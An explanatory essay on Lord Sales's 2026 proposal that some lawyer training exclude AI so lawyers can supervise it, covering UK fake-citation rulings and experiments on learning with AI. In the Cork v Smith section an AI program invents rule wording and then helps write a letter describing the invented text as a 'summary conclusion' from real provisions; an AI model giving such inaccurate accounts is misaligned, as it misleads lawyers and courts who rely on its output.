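# Lord Sales's proposal to train lawyers without AI so they can supervise it

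## What Lord Sales said and how his argument runs

In November 2026 the legal press reported a speech in which Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested that some lawyers may have to do part of their training without artificial intelligence. He argued that people will need to check the legal work that AI systems produce, and that they learn to check it largely by doing such work themselves. He also predicted that the profession may shrink, and that a smaller, more intensively trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges would supervise the AI.

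Lord Sales became a barrister in 1985, joined the High Court in 2008, the Court of Appeal in 2014 and the Supreme Court in January 2019, and became the Supreme Court's deputy president in January 2026, according to the court's official biography, *Lord Sales*. The Supreme Court is the final court of appeal for civil cases from the whole of the UK and for criminal cases from England, Wales and Northern Ireland. His position gives the speech weight, but it has no legal force, so no law school, firm or regulator has to act on it.

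Lord Sales spoke at a conference on AI and the legal profession at the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Hilborne (2026) reported the speech on 24 November in *Sales*, an article for the legal news site Legal Futures, and quoted him on each part of his argument.

### Who does legal work, and how they learn it

England and Wales have two main kinds of lawyer. Solicitors deal directly with clients. They give advice, draft contracts and wills, handle the sale of homes and companies, and prepare cases for court. Most work in firms owned by partners, who employ the junior lawyers. Barristers specialise in arguing cases in court and writing opinions on difficult points of law, and solicitors usually bring them in when a case needs it. Both learn partly on the job. New solicitors must pass a central exam, the SQE, and complete two years of qualifying work experience, while new barristers go through a supervised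 period of practical training called pupillage.

Judges decide disputes and give reasons, which later courts may have to follow. They come mainly from experienced barristers and solicitors, with no separate career track like those in France or Germany. A weakness in the training of young lawyers today would therefore reach the senior bench in a couple of decades. Lord Sales had been a barrister for 23 years when he joined the High Court.

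Firms and chambers (barristers' shared offices) traditionally give new lawyers research, document review, note-writing and first drafts. Clients pay for this junior work because they need the result. Lord Sales's argument starts from the claim that the same tasks are also "part of the process by which lawyers learn". His examples were reading cases, drafting notes, conducting disclosure and making bad points.

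Much of English law lies in earlier judgments, and a lawyer has to know which of them govern the problem at hand. Suppose a partner asks a trainee whether a client may cancel a contract because the other side performed late. The trainee finds fifty decisions. Many concern contracts with a clause that the client's contract lacks. A higher court has since overruled a few. In others the judge mentioned lateness only in passing, and later courts need not follow a passing remark. Perhaps three decide the question. An AI tool that goes straight to those three gives the partner the same answer sooner, and if the answer is right the client loses nothing. But the trainee has not seen the forty-seven cases that looked relevant and were not, and according to Lord Sales, a lawyer comes to sense "which cases matter" by sorting through such cases.

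Learning by drafting is different because it depends on a more experienced person's time as well as the junior's effort. The junior writes a note, the other person "pulls it apart", and the junior writes the next one differently.

Disclosure is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must find and hand over relevant documents, including those that damage its own case. Lord Sales said that it shows a young lawyer "how facts emerge untidily from documents". The emails behind a tidy witness statement contain gaps, contradictions and people who misremember dates. Lastly, juniors "make bad points and discover why they are bad", which they can do only if they have had to come up with points of their own. He said that all this produces professional judgment, "if all goes well".

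This is a practitioner's description of an apprenticeship, and Lord Sales did not offer research to support it. It is plausible, and others who study the profession share it. In April 2026, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argued in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis* that AI is taking over the very work that has trained junior lawyers in the past. Neither account establishes how much of this work a trainee needs to do. A trainee may learn a great deal from the first fifty cases and very little from the next five hundred, and plenty of document review is simple repetition. If trainees learn mostly from a small part of the work, the profession could hand the rest to AI with little harm to their education.

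### Three ways for a human check to fail

Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the work. A solicitor who drafted leases unaided for ten years and then left them to AI for another ten might no longer notice a missing clause. Failure to acquire a skill means that a learner never develops it because a machine did the work from the start.

Lord Sales spoke of AI's "deskilling effect" on junior lawyers. Strictly, most of them have little skill to lose, and their problem is failing to acquire it. The word better fits his remark about judges. If they stop researching, analysing and writing because machines do these things for them, he said, their "critical faculties will atrophy". A period of training without AI at the age of 23 could address a failure to acquire a skill, but it would do much less for a judge of 60, who would need regular practice to keep one. Legal Futures'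 *Competence in an AI world* (2026), a commentary published four days before the report of the speech, similarly describes competence in its subtitle as "not just an early-career problem".

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, and it can affect even skilled people. A partner who would catch a flaw in a trainee's memo may miss the same flaw in a memo from an AI tool that has been right the last two hundred times. Training without AI may not cure this. It might give lawyers the confidence to disagree with a machine, but lawyers who trained entirely without AI would have had no practice in noticing how it goes wrong.

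### The argument in steps

The numbering below, and some of the links between the steps, are a reconstruction from the passages that Hilborne quoted.

1. Junior work produces legal services and also trains lawyers. This is a claim of fact.
2. AI will do more and more of that work, and firms will need junior lawyers less. This is a prediction, although the change began some time ago: Sales (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Evidence*, already gave the use of AI to streamline disclosure as an example of the technology in legal proceedings.
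3. New lawyers will then fail to acquire the skills that the work used to teach, and experienced lawyers and judges will lose theirs. This too is a prediction, and it rests on a claim about cause and effect.
4. Humans must still check what AI produces. Lord Sales presented this as something on which "we insist", which makes it a statement of present policy.
5. Checking takes the skills that people acquire by doing the work. This is a claim of fact.
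6. Legal education, law firms and perhaps the judiciary may therefore need to protect some training from AI, and to spend more on the people who will do the supervising. This is a recommendation, and a tentative one.
7. The profession may nevertheless need far fewer lawyers to produce the same amount of legal work. This is a prediction.

Lord Sales's main argument is that a human must check an AI-generated judgment, but the training that equips people to do so is disappearing. He called this an "extraordinary situation" and "not a sustainable model". Dropping the requirement for a human check would also resolve the conflict, but he chose to preserve the training.

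The argument depends heavily on how long the rule will last. Training a lawyer to supervise others takes ten years or more, so it is worthwhile only if human checking still catches errors that matter in the late 2030s. The fact that "we insist" on checking today does not establish that it will. Lord Sales spoke of the "sophisticated human judgement" needed to supervise "increasingly capable AI tools". He seems to mean that as the tools improve, the remaining mistakes get harder to see, so the checker has to be better. That may well be right for a while, but "increasingly capable" tools could also improve until even a well-trained checker corrects very little. The passages in Hilborne's report do not address that possibility.

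The claim that checking draws on the same skills as doing is easier to defend, at least for errors of omission. Anyone can look up whether a case cited in a memo exists, but to see that the memo leaves out the strongest case on the other side, a reader has to know that case or suspect that there is one. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession goes further, describing four ingredients that multiply together to produce good results from AI, with subject expertise as the limiting one. If the ingredients do multiply, a user with almost no expertise gets almost nothing of value from even an excellent system. But this is a model, and no measurements support the multiplication. Nobody in England and Wales has a standard way to measure how well a lawyer checks AI work, and Legal Futures points out that neither the Solicitors Regulation Authority nor the Bar Standards Board, the regulators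 of solicitors and barristers, yet offers a practical way to assess it. Until one exists, it will be hard to tell whether lawyers who trained without AI supervise it any better.

The end of Lord Sales's argument is also in tension with its start. He described learning that happens on real cases, with a client waiting and a senior lawyer who needs the note to be right. Under his proposal, people would have to research, analyse, draft and reason without AI in parts of their legal education or professional development. This protected training would often have to use exercises, because a client will not readily pay for a junior to spend two days on research that an AI system could do in minutes. If exercises can build the same judgement, junior work was never as essential as he suggested, but if they cannot, protected training will be a weak substitute for what the profession is losing. Exercises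 can probably build some of that judgement, since he called junior work only "part of" the process of learning, so the proposal's value depends on how much of that process can take place outside client work.

Supervising AI output means checking, correcting and taking responsibility for work that an AI system has produced. Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026) observes that much of this supervision still looks the way it did before AI. The resemblance can mislead, because a partner who corrects a junior's draft improves the document and also makes the junior a slightly better lawyer. When the partner corrects an AI system's draft, the document still improves, but a junior learns from the correction only if someone makes the effort to involve them.

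That lost by-product explains why Lord Sales expected the result to be "economically uncomfortable". A firm that cuts out costly junior work, he said, may become more productive in the short run but go a decade without building up "its own human capital", meaning its people's skills, considered as an asset. While clients paid for junior work, firms got much of their training as a side effect. Once AI does that work, a firm that wants trained people has to pay for the training separately. Lord Sales expected the number of lawyers to fall, perhaps sharply, and investment in some of those who remain to rise. Total training spending could rise or fall. A firm that halved its intake and doubled its spending on each recruit would spend the same as before.

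### What he did not propose

The headline on the Legal Futures report, "Train lawyers of future without AI so they can supervise it", is stronger than the speech. The closest passage in the report is Hilborne's paraphrase that, "paradoxically", some lawyers may need to train without AI as it improves. Lord Sales's quoted words are narrower: "There may need to be protected parts of legal education and professional development". AI would presumably be allowed in the rest of the training, and he said "may" throughout. He also thought that AI could become "an extraordinarily powerful servant of the rule of law", and he was open to trying it as a first-instance decision-maker in some kinds of case.

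Lord Sales did not make clear who would get the protected training. Protected parts of a law degree or a professional examination would apply to everybody, because students take them before any firm has chosen whom to invest in. But he described the heavier investment as being for a "smaller cadre" picked by law firms, and added that the same may apply to judicial training. Training everybody would give every lawyer some ability to check AI output, but the cost per person would have to be modest. If firms trained only a cadre, they would have to guess early in people's careers who will be supervising AI ten years later, and the lawyers they passed over might practise with tools whose mistakes they could not recognise. The two policies can be combined, and Lord Sales probably meant something of both.

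He also left the practical details open. Hilborne's report includes no figure for how much of a lawyer's training should be free of AI, or for how many years, and no definition of AI. The term is hard to define for this purpose now that standard legal research databases have AI features.

### Whether his view has changed

Lord Sales has lectured on AI since at least 2019, and his view that humans must keep control has changed less than his view of which expertise is scarce. Sales (2019), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, said the gap was in technical knowledge, because lawyers, himself included, did not understand computer code. He proposed an expert commission of coders, assisted by lawyers and ethicists, to scrutinise important algorithms in the public interest. He conceded that this meant "an expert elite monitoring an expert elite" and thought this was to some degree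 unavoidable. He treated the lawyers' own skill, the careful analysis of rights and obligations, as something they already had and should bring to the task. Machines might one day decide hard cases as well as human judges, he said, "but we are not there yet". Six years later Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, discussed the erosion of officials' skills. He worried that officials exercising a discretion would come to rely "unthinkingly" on an algorithm's result, and he warned of "judgmental atrophy". He suggested that an official could lawfully use an automated system by showing meaningful oversight, consideration of all the relevant data, and "the authority and competence to change the decision". He did not consider where that competence would come from. He does so in the 2026 speech, where he also applies the worry about atrophy to lawyers and judges, whose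 legal skills he had taken for granted in 2019.

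## False citations in the High Court: what checking AI work requires

Lawyers already have a legal duty to carry out the human check that Lord Sales said "we insist" on. Two High Court judges set out that duty in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a ruling of 6 June on two cases in which lawyers had put false authorities before a court. An authority is an earlier judgment or a piece of legislation cited to support a point. The High Court, which has the power to hold lawyers to account for how they conduct a case, heard the two together because in both it seemed that someone might have used AI and that nobody had checked the result.

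### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

Frederick Ayinde had asked Haringey council, in London, for temporary housing while it reviewed a decision that he had no priority need for a home. The council did not provide it, so the Haringey Law Centre, a charity, challenged it in court on his behalf. A barrister still in pupillage wrote the grounds of the claim. She cited five cases that do not exist, one of them supposedly from the Court of Appeal. The reference number she gave for the first belongs to a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house someone during a review, but the word in the Act is "may".

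The barrister should have checked her own work, and the law centre's solicitor should have checked it after her. He had never made a habit of looking up the authorities that barristers supplied, because it had not occurred to him that one would cite cases that did not exist. The council's solicitor did look them up, and in February 2025 he wrote to say he could not find them. The law centre asked the barrister for copies and got none. In March it sent the council a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". The solicitor's only edits were to change "me" and "I" to "we".

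Mr Justice Ritchie, who first dealt with the matter, ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He also cut the barrister's fee by £2,000 and the law centre's by £5,000, according to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced "fake citations" to court*.

The barrister denied having used AI tools for her research, but later said she might have unknowingly picked up AI summaries from internet searches. The High Court thought that either she had deliberately included fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The judges still decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior. They also wanted answers from the people who had trained her, supervised her and signed off her pupillage, which proceedings against her alone could not provide. She said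 nobody had checked any of her written work in the second half of her pupillage, while her chambers disputed that her supervision had been inadequate. The court referred her to the Bar Standards Board, asking it to consider her supervision as well as her conduct, and referred the solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million. He and his solicitor put forty-five citations before the court in letters and witness statements. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who received the citation. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them, did not support the point or had nothing to do with the dispute. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without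 checking. A barrister had also seen the papers and advised against making the application, but he had not pointed out the fakes.

The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were false, so he was not in contempt. But it found "a lamentable failure to comply with the basic requirement to check" and referred him to his regulator.

The judges said that any lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, before using them in professional work. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, just as they are responsible for relying on the work of a trainee or a pupil. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone in their organisation understands these duties, and in future cases the court will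 ask whether they did. Regulators had been issuing warnings since 2023, but the judges concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient".

### When the supervisors fail

Five months later, in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals among other things, dealt with a solicitor who had let a junior's false citations through. The junior was the solicitor's brother, whom the firm first described as a part-time trainee and later as a "very junior caseworker". He had written the grounds of a claim, citing four authorities under wrong references. The judge who first read the papers had decided one of those cases himself, and he could find none that supported the point.

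The tribunal called the case "principally about supervision". The judges said it did not matter whether "a hapless trainee" or ChatGPT had introduced the errors, because the supervisor had to find them. They thought a supervisor who misses a junior's false citations was likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses his own, since the supervisor also fails "to aid the development of more junior lawyers". Like Lord Sales, the judges treated correcting a junior's work as part of the junior's training.

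The solicitor in that case was in charge of compliance at his firm and did not realise that an ordinary Google search can return AI-generated text. The law centre in *Ayinde* was short of money. Pinsent Masons, the firm in the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), had neither excuse. Mason (2026) wrote in the New Law Journal that the ruling alarmed law firm leaders because the culprit was a large multinational firm rather than a lone individual.

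Pinsent Masons had asked the court to transfer a group of insolvency cases from one practitioner to another and to release the outgoing practitioner from liability. Judge Mullen asked what power he had to release a liquidator. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting, and the answer quoted a rule that gave that power. The rule number was real, but the actual rule concerns who may apply for a transfer, and the quoted words appear nowhere in the insolvency rules. The program's replies also contained repeated advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The last such reply came at 2.42pm on 30 March 2026, and the junior sent the letter to the court at 2.51pm.

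Two senior lawyers had approved the letter. The partner, who had more than 25 years' experience, took the quotation at face value, and the senior associate gave the letter only a cursory look because the partner had already seen it. Neither knew that the junior had used AI. The senior associate had more reason than most to be suspicious, since she had once searched the Insolvency Act for this power without finding it, but she assumed that the junior had found something she had missed. Judge Mullen was in much the same position. He looked at that part of the rules from time to time and was "taken aback" to hear of a clear provision he had never noticed, so he looked it up.

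When the court asked where the words came from, the junior used the AI program to help write a second letter explaining them. It described the invented text as a "summary conclusion" drawn from three real provisions, though nobody had drawn any such conclusion from them. This time the senior associate checked that the references were accurate, but her check did not reveal that at least two of the provisions had no bearing on a liquidator's release, as she later accepted.

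Judge Mullen criticised the firm and the two senior lawyers by name and left any further action to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, to which the firm had already reported itself. He accepted that AI may provide a starting point for research, but said that even a very junior lawyer still has to do the research and the thinking.

### How common the cases are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026) recorded that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

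The barrister Matthew Lee's UK tracker of AI hallucinations and fake citations reached 100 entries in late October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He recalls knowing of only two or three cases in February 2025, when he expected better technology to make the problem insignificant by now. The tracker includes suspected and disputed incidents, so an entry does not prove that anybody used AI. On his provisional count, 64% of the entries concern people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18% concern lawyers or law firms acting for others. Protected training for lawyers would not prevent most incidents like those in the first group.

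Lawyers with ample resources continue to cite false authorities. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, has cited a fictitious authority to the High Court more than once. Rose (2026) reported the most recent case on 2 November in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. The judges in that case found that the false citation did not affect the outcome. The Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of potential AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*.

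All these figures count only errors that somebody noticed. Fake cases are unusually easy to notice because an opponent or a judge eventually tries to read them and cannot. The lists therefore probably overstate fake cases as a share of AI errors, and they cannot show how many subtler errors went unnoticed.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose a café owner hires a builder to refit her kitchen by 1 March. In early April he still has not finished, so she wants to end the contract and hire someone else. Her solicitor asks an AI system for a memo on whether she can.

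The memo might rely on a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. Anyone in the office can discover this by searching for the case name in a database of judgments.

Or it might cite a real decision in which a client lawfully ended a building contract over a month's delay. The search would find this decision, but the contract in that case had a clause making the completion date essential, and the café owner's doesn't. Somebody has to read the judgment carefully and compare it with her contract to discover the difference.

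In the third version every case is real and every summary is accurate. The memo sensibly concludes that a month's delay is not by itself serious enough to end the contract. But in mid-March the café owner had emailed the builder to give him a final two weeks, and the builder missed that deadline too. Missing a reasonable final deadline can give the client a right to end the contract even when the original delay did not. The memo leaves this out, but since nothing in it is false, the solicitor could read every case it cites without finding the gap. A solicitor who had handled a dozen building disputes would probably have asked about a final deadline before opening the memo.

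The rulings are full of the first kind of error, and plausible details don't show that a case is real. When the judges of the Upper Tribunal asked Google's AI search about a fictitious case called Horleston, they got several different lists of the judges who had supposedly decided it, all of whom could plausibly have been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time. But the remedy is simple. Lawyers who use the tribunal's claim form for judicial review, the procedure for challenging a public body's decision, must now certify that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it and that it supports the point. Software can do the first two checks, and Charlotin has already built an automated reference checker. Such a checker has to consult a real database, because even specialist AI research tools sometimes invent authorities, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points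 out.

The third item on the form covers the second kind of error, and a lawyer cannot honestly certify it without reading the case. Many of the real cases cited in *Al-Haroun* did not support the arguments they were cited for. The same was true in an earlier tax appeal that the High Court described in its ruling, where a man without a lawyer had used AI to prepare his arguments. Checking for this error takes legal skill, but not necessarily decades of experience. A judicial assistant drew up the list of bad citations in *Al-Haroun*, and judicial assistants are usually lawyers near the start of their careers.

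Courts rarely see the third kind. If nobody notices the missing argument, the client loses or settles for less, and no judge rules on it. The closest example in these cases is the question that led to the trouble in *Cork v Smith*. The firm had not used AI for the original application, which contained no false citations. Judge Mullen queried it because he knew that the Insolvency Act appears to leave the release of a liquidator in these circumstances to a government minister. He did not decide whether the court also has that power, but only someone familiar with the subject would have thought to ask.

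### How far the rulings support Lord Sales

The false citation cases support Lord Sales's proposal less than their number might suggest. Most of the lawyers could have caught the errors with a few minutes on a free website, and a requirement to check or a software tool can make sure that somebody does so. The partner in *Cork v Smith* trained long before generative AI existed, as Lord Sales wants future lawyers to train without it, but his training did not help because he never looked at the rule.

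Lord Sales has a stronger case on the second and third kinds of error, which require trained judgement. For the second, he may be able to protect much of what he wants by making sure that every new lawyer has read a great many judgments closely, which is a modest and fairly inexpensive aim. The third is the best reason for training a group of lawyers more intensively, but the rulings contain very little evidence about it. They do not show how often AI systems miss the better argument, how often experienced lawyers notice, or whether those lawyers would notice less if they had trained with AI from the start.

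## Experiments on people who learn with AI

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody can yet compare lawyers who spent ten years learning with generative AI against lawyers who learned without it. Researchers have instead run much shorter experiments in which they teach people something, let a randomly chosen group use AI, then take the AI away and test everyone. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a clear difference in the later scores is probably due to the AI. These experiments are the best available test of Lord Sales's claim that people who learn with AI fail to acquire the skill. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences in what the learners let the AI do for them.

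### Better practice, worse exam

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn term of 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

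The researchers varied only the practice and assigned whole classes at random. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others could also use a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a tutoring version of the same chatbot. Teachers had given this version the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils commonly make, and its instructions were to give hints without revealing the answer.

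On the practice problems, pupils with only books scored about 28%, those with the plain chatbot about 42%, and those with the tutoring version about 65%. In the exam, where nobody had AI, the books group scored 32%. The plain chatbot group scored about 27%, a sixth lower, and the tutoring group scored almost the same as the books group.

The plain chatbot raised pupils' mathematics practice scores by about half but lowered their exam scores. The practice scores measured assisted performance, meaning what a pupil and a chatbot can do together, while the exam scores measured the skill that remained without the chatbot. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that the pupils had learned more. A partner in a law firm is usually in a similar position. When she reads a memo that a trainee wrote with AI, she cannot tell how much of the reasoning the trainee could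 have done alone.

Trainees may not know how much they have learned either. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils with the plain chatbot did not believe they had learned less. Pupils with the tutoring version thought it had improved their exam results, which was also wrong. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar gap with logic puzzles. They predicted people's later unaided scores from their scores with AI, and the predictions were too high for those who had asked the AI for help. People chose whether to ask, though, so some of the gap may reflect differences between those who asked and those who did not.

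The plain chatbot's mistakes do not seem to explain the harm it did. It answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. But when Bastani and colleagues compared the problems it usually got right with those it usually got wrong, they found that its errors of logic, by far the more common kind, lowered practice scores without clearly making exam scores worse. The pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that pupils had used it as a "crutch". A current system would get nearly all of these problems right, but pupils who copied its answers would still not have worked them out themselves, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a problem with an old model.

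The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment cannot show whether the harm lasts. The harm was moderate, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average).

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports the same pattern in randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI but worse once it was gone, and they were more likely to give up. For junior lawyers, giving up may matter as much as the lower scores, because legal research involves long stretches of not finding the answer, and a trainee who stops after ten minutes will learn little from it.

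### Programmers and the skill of finding faults

Programmers are a closer comparison, because many now spend their days reviewing AI-written code, much as lawyers may come to review AI-written memos. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used the language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everybody then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

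The programmers who had used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged about two thirds. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical programmer who worked without AI would outscore roughly three quarters of those who used it. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The quiz tested concepts, reading code and debugging, which means finding what is wrong with code and why. The gap between the groups was widest on debugging, the skill in these experiments closest to the supervision Lord Sales has in mind. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison and the groups were small, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. But they have a plausible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical AI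 user ran into one. This fits Lord Sales's remark about juniors and their bad points.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took its code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
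| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, ended by handing over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find the faults or check the code, again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well as those who had no AI. Those who had the AI do the checking scored worst and were also the slowest. The table does not show that these habits caused the scores, because nobody assigned the habits at random. A programmer who is curious enough to ask for explanations may do well on a quiz whatever tools she has. Anthropic does not claim in its own summary of the study that the habits caused the scores.

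The experiment has other limits. It lasted about an hour, and the quiz followed within minutes. The participants also had less reason to learn Trio than they would if their jobs depended on it.

A supervisor needs both general skill and an understanding of the particular piece of work in front of her. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested that understanding. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some students had an AI agent that edited their code directly and let them accept or reject each change. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent got more of the page right and finished sooner, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

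Those students had acted as reviewers and could inspect every change before accepting it, but they still understood the result less well than students who had done the writing. This casts doubt on the idea that junior lawyers can learn their trade by checking AI drafts from the first day. The experiment also gives some support to Lord Sales's belief that checking depends on skill acquired earlier. Students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better, whichever tool they used, although with the agent the beginners' pages were as good as the experts'. Every student had some form of AI, so the experiment can't show how either way of using it compares with working without it.

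### Learners who did better with AI

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed a random half to use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. In a test straight afterwards, without AI, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations) than the others, who averaged 56%. On a surprise test a week later, the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students broke the rules during the first test, more of them in the AI group, and the researchers estimate that this accounts for around a fifth of the first gain. Nobody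 broke the rules a week later, when the AI group also wrote better essays without AI.

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also reports a gain. The researchers gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook before a test. Students who could question an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students who had only the text. Another group could use the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes. The researchers had predicted that this group would do best because it would have to think before asking, but its scores were not clearly better than those of students without AI.

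Contractor and Reyes collected 14 other studies and calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, though results varied widely and many of the studies used specially designed tutors. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Stanford SCALE's review of research on schools, identified 20 rigorous studies. It concludes more cautiously that AI often improves pupils' work while they have it, but that the gains can shrink or vanish in tests without it.

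Part of the explanation is what work the AI could do for the learners. The students in Berlin had to understand a text, and had no essay or problem set that the tutor could complete for them. The pupils in Turkey and the programmers had tasks that the AI could finish. ChatGPT could also write the Middlebury students' essay, but most of them used it mainly to explain things. Contractor and Reyes classified only 9% of the AI users as simply having it do the work. Those students handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage had gone a week later, when they worked without AI. This group was tiny and self-selected, but its results fit the pattern among the programmers.

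Time probably matters too. Students at Middlebury all had 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes stress that they measured how much people learn from a fixed amount of study, and that AI may also change how much time people spend. In a law firm, the effect on time spent could easily be the larger one. A trainee who finishes a memo in one hour instead of eight gets another memo, not seven hours to read cases. Writing eight memos in a day might teach her something that writing one would not, but these experiments were not designed to test that.

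The tests also differed. At Middlebury and in Berlin they consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions about the material, which measure knowledge better than skill. A law student can know the rule on late performance and still fail to see that it decides her client's case.

### Law students and patent lawyers

Most experiments on AI in legal work have measured only how well people perform while using it. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students law exams with and without GPT-4. It helped on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays, and the weakest students did better with it while the strongest did worse. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis. They found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved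 their work only slightly and unevenly.

Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and his colleagues. The study gave six legal tasks to students at Minnesota and Michigan. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* puts the number of students at 127. They worked with no AI, with a legal tool called Vincent AI that looks up sources before it answers, or with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem first. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. Results like these help to explain why firms want AI, but they are scores for work done with AI, so they cannot show what the students could do afterwards without it.

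The study that bears most directly on Lord Sales's claim is a 2026 experiment on that question by Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* summarises the study. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a blog post by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the tasks in detail. About 100 second- and third-year law students played junior lawyers working in an obscure area of property law. First they had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo setting out the legal rule. A randomly chosen half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their memos were 50% to 70% better than the other students'.

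The students then answered multiple-choice questions for ten minutes, without AI or papers. Those who had used AI for the first memo did no worse than the others, although the researchers had predicted they would. Everyone then had up to an hour to write a second memo, again without AI, applying the rule to a new client's problem. The AI users wrote better second memos than the others.

This result counts against any simple claim that using AI stops people from learning law. Schwarcz told Law360 that the AI had helped students understand the legal framework better (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). But students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and the AI users had much better first memos. They may have gained from the memo itself as well as from anything they learned while producing it. The closed-book questions avoid this problem, and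 on those the AI users merely did no worse. With only six questions, the test would have detected only a fairly large difference in either direction.

The last task has had less attention, though it comes closer to supervising AI. Every student had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini's help. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse by accepting changes they should have refused. Haste may be the main reason, though automation bias would produce the same result. Since everybody used AI at this stage, the researchers could not compare the results with revision by hand. Even so, the ability to write a sound memo evidently did not make these students reliable judges of an AI's edits.

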